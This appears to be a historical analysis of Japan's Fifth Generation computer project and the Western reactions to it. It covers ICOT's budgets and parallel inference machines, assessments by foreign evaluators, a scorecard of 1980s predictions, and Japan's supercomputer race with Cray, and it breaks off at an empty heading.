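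In 1976 MITI tried to build an automated software factory, with 17 companies and 7.5 billion yen over five years. The researchers chose to support PL/I, a programming language that few customers wanted to use. They also designed their tools for batch processing, in which a programmer submits a whole program and waits for the result. By the time they finished, programmers were switching to terminals that let them write and correct programs interactively. Cusumano considered most of the cooperative software efforts of that period embarrassing failures.

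Unlike the makers of memory chips, software planners had to guess how people would be working several years later. The Fifth Generation project was more like the software projects than the chip project, because its planners committed to logic programming years before anyone knew whether customers would want it. Cusumano still judged Japanese companies close to the forefront in managing large programming jobs, which requires discipline more than new ideas.

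ICOT itself seems to have improved. Fuchi invited Manuel Hermenegildo of the University of Texas to exchange ideas on parallel logic languages in August and September 1988. Hermenegildo reported on the visit in *Research on Parallel Logic Language Implementation and Architecture at ICOT* and called it a remarkable experience. Rishiyur Nikhil of MIT visited five Japanese laboratories in April 1991 and was very impressed by the machines. He thought many of the researchers were still very weak in software, but not those at ICOT. Both men worked on parallel computing, so they were good judges of ICOT's specialty and probably more sympathetic to it than most AI researchers.

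### How JTEC's panels worked

The United States government began to organise regular visits of its own in the early 1980s. George Gamota, a physicist who had overseen research at the Defense Department, described how the programme started in *Technology Assessment in the U.S.-Japan Context*. He had found American knowledge of foreign technology inadequate except in weapons. When the White House asked about another country's research, officials mostly replied from memory at short notice. He persuaded the Commerce Department to act in late 1982, which led to the Japanese Technology Evaluation Program, first called JTECH and later JTEC.

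Each panel drew specialists in one technology from universities, companies and government. Members spent about four to six weeks on the work and visited laboratories in Japan, and at least one of them spoke Japanese. Each specialist then wrote and signed a chapter, which Gamota considered safer than having an official write up a short meeting in Washington. The chairman drew up a chart that rated Japan's current position and showed whether it was gaining or losing ground. Some people found these charts simplistic, but Gamota defended them as a way to make experts state a conclusion others could understand.

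The organisers sent drafts to experts in both countries. If an author and a Japanese reviewer could not agree, the author's statement stayed in the text and the reviewer's comment went into a footnote. This was a good check on factual mistakes but probably did less to correct errors of judgement, because Japanese researchers who were proud of their work had little reason to object to a flattering assessment.

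Gamota wanted the panels to stay within their technical expertise and leave political and economic questions to others. But the programme's stated aim was to compare Japanese and American research and draw conclusions about American economic competitiveness over the next ten to fifteen years (JTEC, 1992). Computer scientists can judge a prototype, but predicting its effect on world trade takes a different skill, so the panels' descriptions of laboratories are more reliable than their long-range forecasts.

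Getting information was easier than Americans had assumed. Gamota had expected a secretive country but came to believe that Japan published more in English than Americans could use. Japanese laboratories rarely refused visits, and the hardest to arrange were to the Japanese branches of American companies. In 1984 a Japanese colleague told him it was about time Americans paid attention, since they ignored even the Japanese journals published in English.

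The panel on computer science was among the first. Brandin (1984) and six co-authors set out its assessment in *JTECH panel report on computer science in Japan* that December, the same month as the Canadian report. *Japanese technology assessment*, a book that collects this report and three others from the programme, looked ahead about two decades. A second panel, on advanced computing, reported in 1987 and dealt almost entirely with the Fifth Generation project. ICOT was then about halfway through the project and had not reached the final phase.

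Gamota reviewed these and later JTEC studies in about 1991. The teams had followed Japanese software for seven years, and Japan still trailed the United States despite large investments. He listed software as one of the few fields where Japan's long-term spending had not worked. Japanese universities so disappointed the early teams that for some time few later teams wanted to visit them, except to be polite. Weak universities mattered more for AI than for chips, because most of AI's basic ideas had come from universities. Japanese companies apparently knew about the weakness, since some chose to pay for basic research in AI and software in the United States.

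Gamota reported that many people considered the ICOT project a disappointment. He agreed that it had not achieved all its goals but thought it had taught Japan things that would be critical to the next stage of computing. As the founder of JTEC, he had reason to defend the value of watching Japan closely, but he did not exaggerate the project's success. The panels were also willing to rate Japan highly where the evidence supported it, as JTEC did in 1990 for electronic components and data storage.

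### Japan's AI companies

A national lead in AI would have required companies that could use the research, and in 1984 Japan had few of them. In an article for business readers, which the newsletter Technical Japanese Translation (1984) reprinted in September, Dario Robertson thought Japan's private AI sector was at about the stage the American one had reached in 1980. He reported that only a handful of Japanese computer companies had significant AI research of their own, and that they were very short of people who could build expert systems. Graduate students on short contracts did much of the work.

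Japanese companies were buying AI from abroad. Robertson gives the example of CSK, a software company with 3,421 employees. In November 1983 it obtained the Japanese rights to KEE, a tool for building expert systems, from IntelliGenetics, an American company that Feigenbaum had helped to found. CSK paid $450,000 in licence fees for the first year and bought about $1 million of IntelliGenetics shares. It then set up an AI research institute, and Feigenbaum spoke at its seminar in June 1984. CSK also acquired a stake in an American company that made translation software.

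These deals show fairly clearly that the United States was ahead of Japan in expert systems, and also how Japan might catch up. Robertson expected Japanese companies to grow much faster than American ones had, because they could license foreign products and use published research. He thought it "quite possible" that they would match or surpass the American private sector within five years, or by about 1989.

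Robertson's account of the present is more convincing than his forecast. He was president of NEXSYS International, an American company that sold AI in Japan and was one of the two companies his article compared. He presented the Japanese industry's immaturity as a reason to invest in it, so he had an interest in predicting fast growth. Buying foreign products also fits the earlier pattern in which Japanese companies copied a leader and then improved on it. But a company that licensed an expert system also got its weaknesses, and no expert system available in 1984 had common sense.

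The Canadians found that Japanese companies differed in their enthusiasm for ICOT. Oki had apparently lost the contract for the workstation to Mitsubishi and built one anyway, which suggested to the visitors that it expected to make money from the technology. Managers at Oki said they had sent ICOT four or five of their best young engineers, unlike the "third-raters" from other companies. Mitsubishi said the same of its engineers. The visitors noticed much less enthusiasm at Fujitsu, the largest Japanese computer maker and a central member of the project. This matches what McCorduck had heard at Hitachi two years earlier, and suggests that enthusiasm was lowest at the companies with the most to lose from a new kind of computer.

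### Why the visitors still wanted a response

Aleliunas and colleagues had found weak software, an apparent design error and discouraging results for parallel machines. Surprisingly, they still told the Canadian government that a national programme was essential and must begin immediately. They warned that otherwise Canada would slip slowly into the role of an underdeveloped country.

The Canadian team argued that Japanese companies had won markets in cars, shipbuilding and consumer electronics by steady improvement, with few dramatic breakthroughs. The team thought building reasoning machines mostly meant combining existing technologies, which would suit Japan's strengths. Even if ICOT had chosen the wrong language, it was training many engineers and giving them experience with real prototypes. If the market for reasoning machines became as large as the whole computer industry of 1984, the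 team expected the Japanese to be "in the driver's seat". It admitted that nobody knew how large the market would be even in five years.

The weakest part of the Canadians' argument is the claim that existing technologies would be enough. If McCarthy was right about common sense, some of the necessary technology did not exist yet. The Canadians partly recognised this when they warned that translation was extremely difficult and advised Canada to set modest goals. Their argument works better for expert systems in banks, forestry or oil exploration, which they also recommended and which did not need general intelligence.

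They were also asking for money for people like themselves. They wanted the programme to fund joint research by universities and industry, and they wanted the council that already funded Canadian university research to run it. They called the universities Canada's main source of expertise in the field. This does not make the proposal wrong, and Canada might well have benefited from more computing research, but the case for it depended little on what they had seen in Japan.

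### Did Americans doubt the threat at the time?

The historian Colin Garvey argues that many Americans only later said they had always doubted the Japanese threat. The published record supports him in part. Some experts certainly expressed doubts in 1983 and 1984, before anyone knew how the project would end. But they mostly doubted that Japan would solve the hard problems of AI. Several of them still took Japanese competition in computing seriously, as these examples show:

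| Writer or speaker | Date | What they doubted | What they still expected or wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Schwartz | April 1983 | That AI would arrive soon | Japanese dominance in supercomputers unless Americans organised their research |
| Weizenbaum | October 1983 | That the machines would really understand anything | Remarkable Japanese hardware, though not far ahead of American designs |
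| McCarthy | April 1984 | That ICOT would achieve common sense in ten years | Working parallel machines, and more basic research in the United States |
| Robertson | August 1984 | That Japanese AI companies were yet as good as American ones | A Japanese industry that might equal or pass them within five years |
| Aleliunas and colleagues | December 1984 | That large parallel machines would be easy to build | A Japanese lead if a market developed, and a Canadian programme |

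Only Weizenbaum and McCarthy came close to dismissing the threat itself, and McCarthy did so most plainly in notes he left out of the published review. Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, had rejected the direst predictions in testimony to Congress, but he was talking about supercomputers. Many Americans doubted in 1983 that Japan would build thinking machines, but far fewer, at least among those who wrote about it, were unworried about Japan.

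This test is incomplete because people who kept their doubts to themselves left no record. A better one would compare what the same person said before and after the project ended. People's actions at the time suggest that many took the project seriously. Gaines wrote in 1984 that Western researchers, after their initial surprise, had quickly adjusted their own work to match the Japanese programme.

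Some researchers may have voiced alarm in public while doubting the project in private. McCarthy saw his Western colleagues using it to spur on their governments. The Canadian team also observed that advocates in other countries were defending their research proposals by comparing them with Japan's. Such a scientist could truthfully say ten years later that he had never believed in the Japanese machines, even though he had cited them in grant applications.

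## How did ICOT's results compare with Western predictions?

ICOT reached the lower end of its target for inference speed. However, it built nothing that understood ordinary language or had common sense, and Japan gained no lead in AI from the project. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's main predictions failed, while McCarthy's came true. Some of the most alarming claims cannot be tested, because they described what would happen if the United States did nothing.

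### Money and staff

In 1983, Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported $450 million in government money for the project, roughly 100 billion yen at the 1981 exchange rate of about 220 yen to the dollar. According to Ishikawa, the government actually spent 54.15 billion yen, about half as much. The shortfall is easy to miss in dollars because the yen almost doubled in value during the project.

Most of the dollar figures cited are conversions of this sum. On 5 June 1992, The New York Times put the cost at $400 million, in a story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Ishikawa's figure was $416.54 million. Later histories of AI often repeat that MITI set aside $850 million in 1981.

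| Figure | Source | Yen per dollar | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | The New York Times, 1992 | 135 | Actual spending, at about the 1991 rate |
| $417 million | Ishikawa, 1993 | 130 | Actual spending, at about the 1992 rate |
| $450 million | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | 220 | The original plan of about 100 billion yen |
| $500 million | Later retellings | 108 | Actual spending, rounded up or converted at about the 1993 rate |
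| $850 million | Later histories of AI | 64 | Perhaps the plan plus expected company money |

The $850 million figure cannot be what MITI spent, because it implies an exchange rate of 64 yen to the dollar, and the yen has never been that strong. It may come from the early expectation that companies would match the government's $450 million, for a total of about $900 million.

Converting each stage's spending at the average exchange rates of its years gives a lower total, roughly $340 million. David Kahaner, an American mathematician who reported on Japanese computing for the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, passed on a breakdown by Koichi Furukawa, a former deputy director of ICOT's research centre. According to Furukawa, MITI spent about 8 billion yen in the initial stage, 22 billion in the intermediate stage, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion in an extra year added for evaluation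 and improvements (Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*).

Furukawa also stated that MITI covered the whole budget. The companies lent staff and may have paid for their own related work, but these totals do not include the matching money that Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected. MITI's spending on the Fifth Generation project was modest even by its own standards, averaging about 5 billion yen a year, compared with about 7 billion a year for its earlier VLSI project on memory chips.

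ICOT's staff grew far beyond the 40 or so researchers who started in 1982. Shunichi Uchida (1994), who managed ICOT's research, reports in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that ICOT had 90 researchers of its own in the 1991 fiscal year, and that another 500 people worked on the project at subcontracted companies. By April 1993, only 40 remained at ICOT and 50 at the companies. Alain Michard (1992), of the French institute INRIA, wrote that ICOT had grown to about 200 people. He was probably counting everyone who had ever worked there, since nearly 200 Japanese researchers had passed through by then.

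### Rules for scoring the claims

ICOT could meet its own targets and still disappoint the people who feared it, so the scorecard below covers Western claims only. It follows these rules:

- A Western writer who merely reported a Japanese target was describing a goal. The target counts as a prediction only if the writer expected Japan to reach it.
- A claim with a date stands or falls at that date. An undated claim that had not come true by the end of 1992 gets the verdict "not by 1992", which is milder than "wrong" because it might have come true later.
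- A conditional claim gets the verdict "not tested" if its condition never came about. If the condition did come about, the rest of the claim counts like any other prediction.
- Vague words such as "advantage" have the meaning that a reader in 1983 would probably have given them.
- Sceptics face the same rules as alarmists.

The third rule matters most. Under it, Feigenbaum and McCorduck get neither credit nor blame for their warning about an agrarian America, because the United States did respond.

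### Inference speed

ICOT ended with five models of what it called the Parallel Inference Machine, or PIM. AIST's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, from the Japanese research institute that keeps the project's archive, gives their maximum sizes:

| Model | Processors | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | Research on machine design and parallel software |
| PIM/m | 256 | Developing parallel software |
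| PIM/c | 256 | Research on machine design and parallel software |
| PIM/k | 16 | Experiments on sharing memory within a group of processors |
| PIM/i | 16 | Experiments on the design of such a group |

The plan Furukawa described had called for a prototype with a thousand processors, but the largest model had about half that number. Uchida wrote of machines with "about 1000" processors, which is true only if one counts the 1,056 processors in all five models together.

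*What is PIM?*, a technical summary from the project, gives a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 inferences per second for each processor of the two main models and about 250 million for a full PIM/p, apparently by multiplying the speed of one processor by 512. The designers of PIM/m reported a peak of 128 million, and Feigenbaum and Shrobe gave a measured figure of 150 million. All three full-machine figures fall near the bottom of the target range of 100 million to 1 billion. Even so, 150 million was at least 1,500 times JIPDEC's estimate for the ordinary computers of 1981.

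The speeds in the summary come from an easy test, a very short program called "append" that joins two lists. Joining the list 1, 2, 3 to the list 4, 5 takes four inferences, one for each item in the first list and one to finish. The program never has to choose between rules or look up much knowledge, so it runs close to the machine's top speed. A program for diagnosing an illness would run more slowly.

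ICOT had also changed what counted as an inference. It started with Prolog, but Prolog had no built-in way of doing several things at once. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT therefore designed a simpler logic language, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1. Suppose one rule can show Mrs Sato's allergy from a blood test and another from her past reactions. If the first rule fails, a Prolog program automatically goes back and tries the second. In KL1, each rule begins with a condition, and the program commits to the first rule it finds whose condition holds and discards the others. This makes parallel work much easier because the processors have fewer alternatives to track, but programmers have to write any search for alternatives themselves. One inference in KL1 therefore did somewhat less than the planners of 1981 had probably imagined.

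The summary equates 250 million inferences per second with about 3.6 billion ordinary instructions, or about 14 instructions per inference. JIPDEC had expected an ordinary computer to need 100 to 1,000. Better software, special hardware, the simpler language and the easy test explain most of the difference. ICOT thus met its speed target with much less computing power than the planners had thought necessary.

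But ordinary computers soon benefited from the better software too. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 that ran on standard workstations. Uchida reports speeds of 2 million inferences per second on a workstation from Sun and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment, both American companies. A single Digital processor was therefore at least six times as fast as one of ICOT's special processors. About 70 Digital processors would have matched a full PIM/p if they could have divided the work perfectly.

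Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, had anticipated this problem. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he wrote that general-purpose machines were improving so fast that they cancelled out a specialised machine's advantage before that machine was ready. American companies designed the workstations that overtook ICOT's processors, so Japan soon lost its lead in speed even in logic programming.

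### Parallel processing

ICOT did better with parallel processing than the discouraging tests of 1984 had suggested. According to Uchida, in late 1991 an ICOT program called MGTP ran faster almost in proportion to the number of processors it used. Bibel confirmed that several of ICOT's programs came close to a proportional speedup.

MGTP proves mathematical theorems. When a rule allows several possibilities, the program splits the problem into cases and follows each one separately. Different processors can work on different cases, but nobody can tell in advance how many further cases each will produce, so a fixed division of the work would leave some processors idle and others overloaded. KL1 and ICOT's operating system made it practical to hand out new work as it appeared. Uchida believed this was probably the first time that major AI programs had gained so much from highly parallel processing.

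ICOT later used MGTP to settle some open problems about quasigroups, mathematical structures that can be written as square tables with every symbol appearing once in each row and column. This was a real achievement in AI. The problems also suited the machine unusually well, because the rules of a quasigroup are short and exact and solving the problems requires no everyday knowledge.

Parallel speed helped less with problems in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. Hervé Gallaire, a French logic programming researcher, praised the theorem prover in *Report on FGCS Project* (1992) but warned that parallelism could not solve every difficult problem.

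### Speech, language and knowledge

ICOT fell far short of the most famous goals of 1981. Fuchi told the final conference in June 1992 that the plans had become much more modest before the project began. Machine translation was no longer a goal, partly because companies were already developing simple translation systems. The plans also left out most of the research on recognising speech and pictures, because MITI had just spent ten years on an earlier project in that field. Cusumano credits the earlier project with some useful results, including Toshiba and Fujitsu products such as machines that read addresses for the post office.

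Edelson's newspaper article of April 1983 described ambitions that ICOT had largely given up a year earlier. Fuchi blamed sensational reporting of the 1981 conference for the project's exaggerated image. That is only partly fair, because JIPDEC itself had published the numbers for translation, speech and pictures.

ICOT continued to study language. Furukawa mentions DUALS, an experimental program for understanding text, and at the final conference ICOT showed prototypes that analysed text structure or generated arguments. None of these was close to the translation system in the original plan. Even Philip Treleaven of University College London, one of the project's warmest defenders, conceded in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) that some of the estimates for speech had been too ambitious.

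Progress on knowledge bases was mixed. The original target was 20,000 rules and 100 million items of data. ICOT built a database system, Kappa, that could store complicated entries such as those in a dictionary, and a language, Quixote, for describing knowledge such as legal rules or reactions in living cells. Uchida admits that Quixote had so many functions that the first version was too slow and unstable. Gallaire thought it needed much more testing before anyone could adopt it. In the largest biological example that Uchida describes, biologists drew hundreds of diagrams of reactions, which ICOT translated into Quixote.

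The legal program HELIC-II combined these pieces. Given the facts of a criminal case, it compared them with earlier cases, applied rules from the penal code and listed possible judgements. Uchida considered it the best overall demonstration of the project's technology, but wrote that its ultimate goal was "still very far away" and that improving it would require much more background knowledge about the law. Feigenbaum had faced the same problem with DENDRAL in the 1960s, and a faster machine did not solve it.

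### Products and the verdict in the press

The New York Times headlined its story of 5 June 1992 "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". It reported that a bold attempt to seize the lead in computing was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japanese computer companies wanted. It attributed the failure to a sudden change in the computer industry. A path that had seemed wise in 1982 no longer matched the industry's direction by 1992, so Japan's patience, usually a strength, had become a weakness. But the newspaper also reported that the project had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science.

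The paper was right about the companies. A committee that MITI set up to assess the project rated the results highly as research but concluded that computer companies could not turn them into products within a few years. Uchida reports this conclusion himself, although he had good reason to present the project well.

The paper was less fair about the software. It sharply contrasted MITI's offer to give the programs away, even to foreigners, with the project's beginnings, when Americans had feared that Japan would leap ahead of them. But ICOT's policy had always been to share its results, and Shapiro (1992), who had studied the project in 1982, found the offer consistent with the original plan. The software's real weakness was that almost all of it ran only on ICOT's own machines. By Uchida's count, just over 2,100 people downloaded it from August 1992 to late 1994, which is respectable for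 research software but tiny for a technology expected to transform the computer industry.

A photograph beside the story carried a remark by Fuchi that critics had once called the project too reckless and now complained "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". In his speech to the conference that week, Fuchi said that the charge of recklessness had rested on a false impression of the project's aims, and that critics were now judging it by goals it had never adopted. Without that context, the printed remark reads like an admission of failure.

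### What the foreign evaluators concluded

ICOT asked foreign researchers for their opinions at a closed workshop on 3 June 1992. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists 21 overseas participants, ten of whom were to speak for ten minutes each. The organisers wanted to hear from leading scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". One of them was Kowalski, a founder of logic programming.

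These reviewers were sympathetic to the project, and some had a stake in its future. Shapiro described the workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. He wrote that members of the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask MITI to keep ICOT running. He belonged to the same circle and made much the same request. He also proposed that ICOT fund about 50 research groups worldwide to use its software, at 10 million yen a year each. The reviewers' criticisms are therefore more convincing than their praise. Their main criticism was that almost nobody was using ICOT's results.

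Gallaire had directed a European laboratory much like ICOT, owned by the computer companies Bull, ICL and Siemens. He wrote that the project's scientific success was "not to be disputed" and called the amount of work amazing. He had never believed ICOT could carry out the most ambitious parts of its plan, but he had expected some of the technology to be in use by the end. He found few applications for real users and no direct effect on computer manufacturers, which disappointed him because Japanese manufacturers had supplied so many of the staff. He still expected them to draw on ICOT's skills once they started building parallel systems.

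Michard, who came from outside the field, was less impressed by the programs ICOT demonstrated. In his *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (Michard, 1992), he praised the machine and its language but thought that researchers elsewhere had developed similar applications on ordinary computers. Shapiro agreed that ICOT had shown that its approach was practical but had not shown that it was better. He had hoped that by 1992 logic programming would have been proven superior and commercial applications would be well under way.

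Others doubted the hardware. Keith Clark (1992) of Imperial College London argued in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that ICOT's lasting legacy would be its software, and asked whether it had needed to build five machines. Evan Tick (1992), an American who had worked at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

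Treleaven gave the most favourable verdict, calling the project a "major success". He offered three reasons:

- The project had pushed Japanese companies to take software seriously. In his view, their software industry had overtaken Europe's during the 1980s and come much closer to America's.
- European governments had copied its way of organising research, with companies and universities working together before they competed over products.
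- Its plan had given researchers everywhere a "road map" that was still useful ten years later.

Treleaven advised on research policy, so he was well placed to judge the effect on European governments. His claim about Japanese software is harder to accept, because he gave no figures for it and Gamota's review of the JTEC studies was much less favourable. None of his three reasons supports the Western forecasts, since Japan could improve its software and inspire European civil servants without leading the world in AI.

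Much of the disagreement came from different views of the project's purpose. Rick Stevens (1992) of the US Argonne National Laboratory wrote in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* that people were unsure whether it was basic research or advanced product development. Bibel thought an economist would have to call the project a total failure, since its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero", but he considered this the wrong test for basic research. He is probably right about how to judge ICOT, but the alarm of 1983 was about industrial power, so economic impact is the right test of whether that alarm was justified.

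### Feigenbaum's own evaluation

*Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993), published ten years after Feigenbaum's warning, describes visits to 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 by a JTEC panel he chaired. The same year, he and fellow panel member Howard Shrobe published their evaluation of ICOT in a special issue of a computing journal. The bibliography site dblp lists a guest editorial in that issue on whether the fifth generation had been a "success or failure".

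Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that ICOT had reached its planned range of speed and built an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. But its applications were only demonstrations that nobody had put to regular use. Japanese computer makers had become disenchanted with the project because it had not produced a stream of applications that customers found effective and because it relied on a family of languages outside the mainstream.

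This assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Fifth Generation* that even partial success would put Japan far ahead. Feigenbaum himself later said that ICOT had partly succeeded and that the companies supposed to profit from it had lost interest. He still admired Japanese companies' use of ordinary expert systems, which had little to do with ICOT's machines. The Stanford University News Service quoted him in 1994 as saying that the companies adopted the technology "without endless analysis and discussion".

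### The scorecard

| Claim | Who and when | What had happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan will gain an "unequivocal advantage" over every other country, perhaps by about 1995 | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | No such advantage; ICOT closed in March 1995 | Wrong |
| Knowledge engineering will dominate computing by the 1990s | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Companies used expert systems, but conventional software dominated | Wrong |
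| If the project succeeds even partly, Japan will take a distant lead in the information business | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | It succeeded partly, and no lead followed | Not by 1992 |
| The project will have enormous spin-offs even if it fails | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Trained engineers and free software, but hardly any commercial use | Not by 1992 |
| Machines will take over the work of producing new knowledge | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | MGTP solved a few problems in one branch of mathematics | Not by 1992 |
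| The project's interim results will change computing | Thornburg, 1983 | They influenced research on logic programming but few computer users | Not by 1992 |
| Japan is threatening the entire US computer industry | Fuqua, November 1983 | Even Japanese manufacturers made little use of ICOT's work | Wrong about AI |
| The project aims at computers that see, listen, talk and think | Edelson, April 1983 | ICOT had dropped most of this work before it started | A goal, not a forecast |
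| Unless Americans organise their research, the leading "thinking programs" will probably be Japanese | Feigenbaum and Schwartz, April 1983 | Americans organised several large programmes | Not tested |
| Without a project of its own, the Defense Department may lose control of AI technology to Japan | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | The department started its own programme | Not tested |
| If Japan leads the knowledge industry, it will become the dominant industrial power | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Japan did not lead it | Not tested |
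| If Japan designs its goods with the new machines, they will be much better than its competitors' goods | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Companies did not adopt the machines | Not tested |
| If a huge market for reasoning machines develops, Japan will be "in the driver's seat" | Aleliunas and colleagues, December 1984 | No such market developed | Not tested |
| ICOT will succeed in building parallel logic machines | McCarthy, 1983–84 | Five models, with speeds in the planned range | Right |
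| ICOT has little prospect of achieving common sense within ten years | McCarthy, 1983–84 | It did not achieve it | Right |
| Japan will build remarkable hardware, but nothing radically in advance of American designs | Weizenbaum, October 1983 | Impressive machines, which American processors soon overtook | Mostly right |
| The prospects for anything like full success are very dim | Weizenbaum, October 1983 | The machines did not understand ordinary language | Right |

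The third result is the most damaging for Feigenbaum and McCorduck. Their best argument was that Japan would lead if the project partly succeeded, and it did partly succeed, but Japan did not lead. If they meant partial success in the market rather than in the laboratory, their claim amounts to little more than that Japan would lead if its products sold well. They were also unlikely to be proved right later, once ICOT had closed and MITI had cut the budget to 1.3 billion yen a year for the last two years.

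The only reason the military claim cannot be judged right or wrong is that the United States had its own AI programme. The claim still looks weak in hindsight, because ICOT developed nothing that American forces needed and gave its software to anyone who asked. American dependence on Japanese chips was more serious, but ICOT's work did not affect it.

### How the sceptics scored

McCarthy's forecast was the best of the period. He predicted which part of the project would work and which would not, and could have been wrong about either. Predicting only that ICOT would fail would have been easier, because extremely ambitious projects are likely to fall short. He also gave the correct reason in advance: common sense needed new discoveries as well as good engineering.

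Weizenbaum did almost as well, although his hardware forecast was vaguer. ICOT's machines were among the most advanced in the world for running logic programs in parallel, and Uchida thought that the general-purpose parallel computers then reaching the market were not yet as large as ICOT's. A logic programming specialist might therefore say that Japan was briefly ahead in design. For almost every other use, American machines were at least as good, and ICOT itself turned to them when it wanted more people to run its software.

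The sceptics were wrong about some things. The Canadian team's doubts about parallel processing proved too strong, although the team had warned that its data were preliminary. Schwartz guessed that AI would arrive over the next couple of centuries. Nobody could judge that guess in 1992, but it was much too slow, since computer programs that hold ordinary conversations came into wide use about forty years after he made it.

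## Where was Japan ahead in computing?

By 1990 Japan was level with or ahead of the United States in memory chips, data storage and supercomputers for scientific calculation. Japanese companies were also at least as good as American ones at using small AI programs in factories and household goods. The fear of Japanese hardware was therefore much better founded than the fear of Japanese thinking machines. But the United States led in microprocessors, personal computers, software and networks, which mattered more in the 1990s.

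### The Superspeed project

MITI ran the Superspeed project from 1981 to 1989, with a target of 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. Fransman (2009), in *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project*, traces it partly to the growing difficulty of speeding up processors that worked through instructions one at a time. New materials such as gallium arsenide promised faster circuits, but companies invested too little in them because nobody knew whether the investment would pay off. MITI's funding was meant to make up the shortfall. Competition with IBM was another motive, as it had been in MITI's earlier computer projects.

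The six companies in the project worked on circuits, machine design and software at the same time. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC jointly assembled the final machine. They were also the only three of the six that went on to sell supercomputers, according to *'Japan Inc.' and Supercomputers* (1995) from TOP500, which ranks the world's 500 most powerful computers twice a year.

MITI probably deserves only some of the credit for what these companies sold. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, an online museum of Japanese computing, Fujitsu announced its first supercomputers in July 1982 and Hitachi followed in August. Both companies must have started designing them before the project could have helped. NEC announced the SX-3 in April 1989, the year the project was due to finish. Its top speed of 22 billion operations a second was more than twice MITI's target.

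The project's exotic circuits had mixed commercial results. An internet post, *New type of computer* (Whitmore, 1990), repeated a trade-press report that a MITI-funded group had built a four-chip computer from superconducting Josephson junctions. No company ever sold a supercomputer made of these junctions, but gallium arsenide circuits reached customers in a machine that Fujitsu announced in September 1992.

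The supercomputer market was tiny, but Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC had other reasons to enter it. Hiroshi Uchida, who led Fujitsu's supercomputer project, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the machines' "very existence will help extend the state of the art" in electronics. Unlike Cray Research, the three companies also made chips, telephone equipment and ordinary computers, so they could apply what they learned to those products even if they sold few supercomputers.

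### How fast were the machines?

Japan's best machines were the fastest in the world at arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The leading supercomputers of the time did this by vector processing, which works like an assembly line. Each calculation takes several ticks of the machine's clock, but once the line is full, it produces a result at every tick. Japanese designers sped up each processor mainly by adding more lines, while Cray kept the number of lines per processor the same and added more processors.

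Simmons, Wasserman and colleagues (1991), in *A Performance Comparison of Three Supercomputers*, tested the newest Fujitsu and NEC machines against a single processor of Cray's Y-MP. The team came from Los Alamos and two Japanese institutes, and it also summarised earlier tests with the laboratory's programs. The dates and advertised speeds below come from the IPSJ Computer Museum. The last column compares the first three machines with Cray's older X-MP and the last two with the Y-MP:

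| Machine | Announced | Advertised peak, billion operations per second | Measured speed on long lists, compared with one Cray processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu VP-200 | July 1982 | 0.5 | 2 to 3 times as fast |
| Hitachi S-810 | August 1982 | 0.63 | Slower overall |
| NEC SX-2 | April 1983 | 1.3 | 2 to 4 times as fast |
| Hitachi S-820 | July 1987 | 3 | Almost twice as fast as the SX-2 |
| Fujitsu VP2600 | December 1988 | 5 | 0.6 to 4 times as fast, before tuning |
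| NEC SX-3 | April 1989 | 22, with four processors | 2 to 8 times as fast |

The SX-3's speed advantage over a Cray depended heavily on the program. One SX-3 processor ran a simulation of explosions in space about eight times as fast as a Cray processor, but it was only 1.3 times as fast on a program that followed the random paths of particles and could not use long lists.

A formula explains most of the difference. If a program spends a fraction *f* of its time on long lists, and a new machine does that part *k* times as fast, the whole program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. With *k* = 8, a program that spends 99 per cent of its time on lists runs about 7.5 times as fast, but one that spends half its time on them only 1.8 times. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a history and review of American supercomputing, describes the same limit, known as Amdahl's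 law, for parallel machines.

Advertised peak speeds also made the Japanese machines look faster than they were in practice. A common operation in scientific programs is to multiply a list of numbers by a constant and add a second list. The SX-3 ran this at about 35 per cent of its peak speed and the VP2600 at about 25 per cent, because neither could fetch numbers from memory fast enough. The Cray reached about 70 per cent.

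Software slowed Fujitsu's machine even more. Its compiler, the program that translates a scientist's code into machine instructions, did not recognise that several important loops worked on lists. One fluid simulation therefore took 10.8 seconds on the VP2600 and 1.0 on the Cray. When programmers marked such loops by hand in the explosion simulation, the VP2600 ran it six to seven times as fast as the Cray. The hardware was excellent, but customers had to do extra work to benefit from it. Kahaner and Wattenberg (1992) likewise found that Japanese supercomputer software generally lagged behind American software.

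These tests compared single processors rather than whole machines. The X-MP that Physics Today described in 1984 had two processors, so a laboratory that could keep both busy might have got about as much work from it as from a VP-200. The Y-MP was also two years older than the machines that beat it. Argonne National Laboratory compared an X-MP with Fujitsu's and Hitachi's first models and found that the Cray did well on many kinds of problem, while the Japanese machines excelled on programs that made heavy use of lists. Japan led in single-processor speed from about 1984, but a laboratory with varied work still had good reason to buy a Cray.

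### Who sold the most supercomputers?

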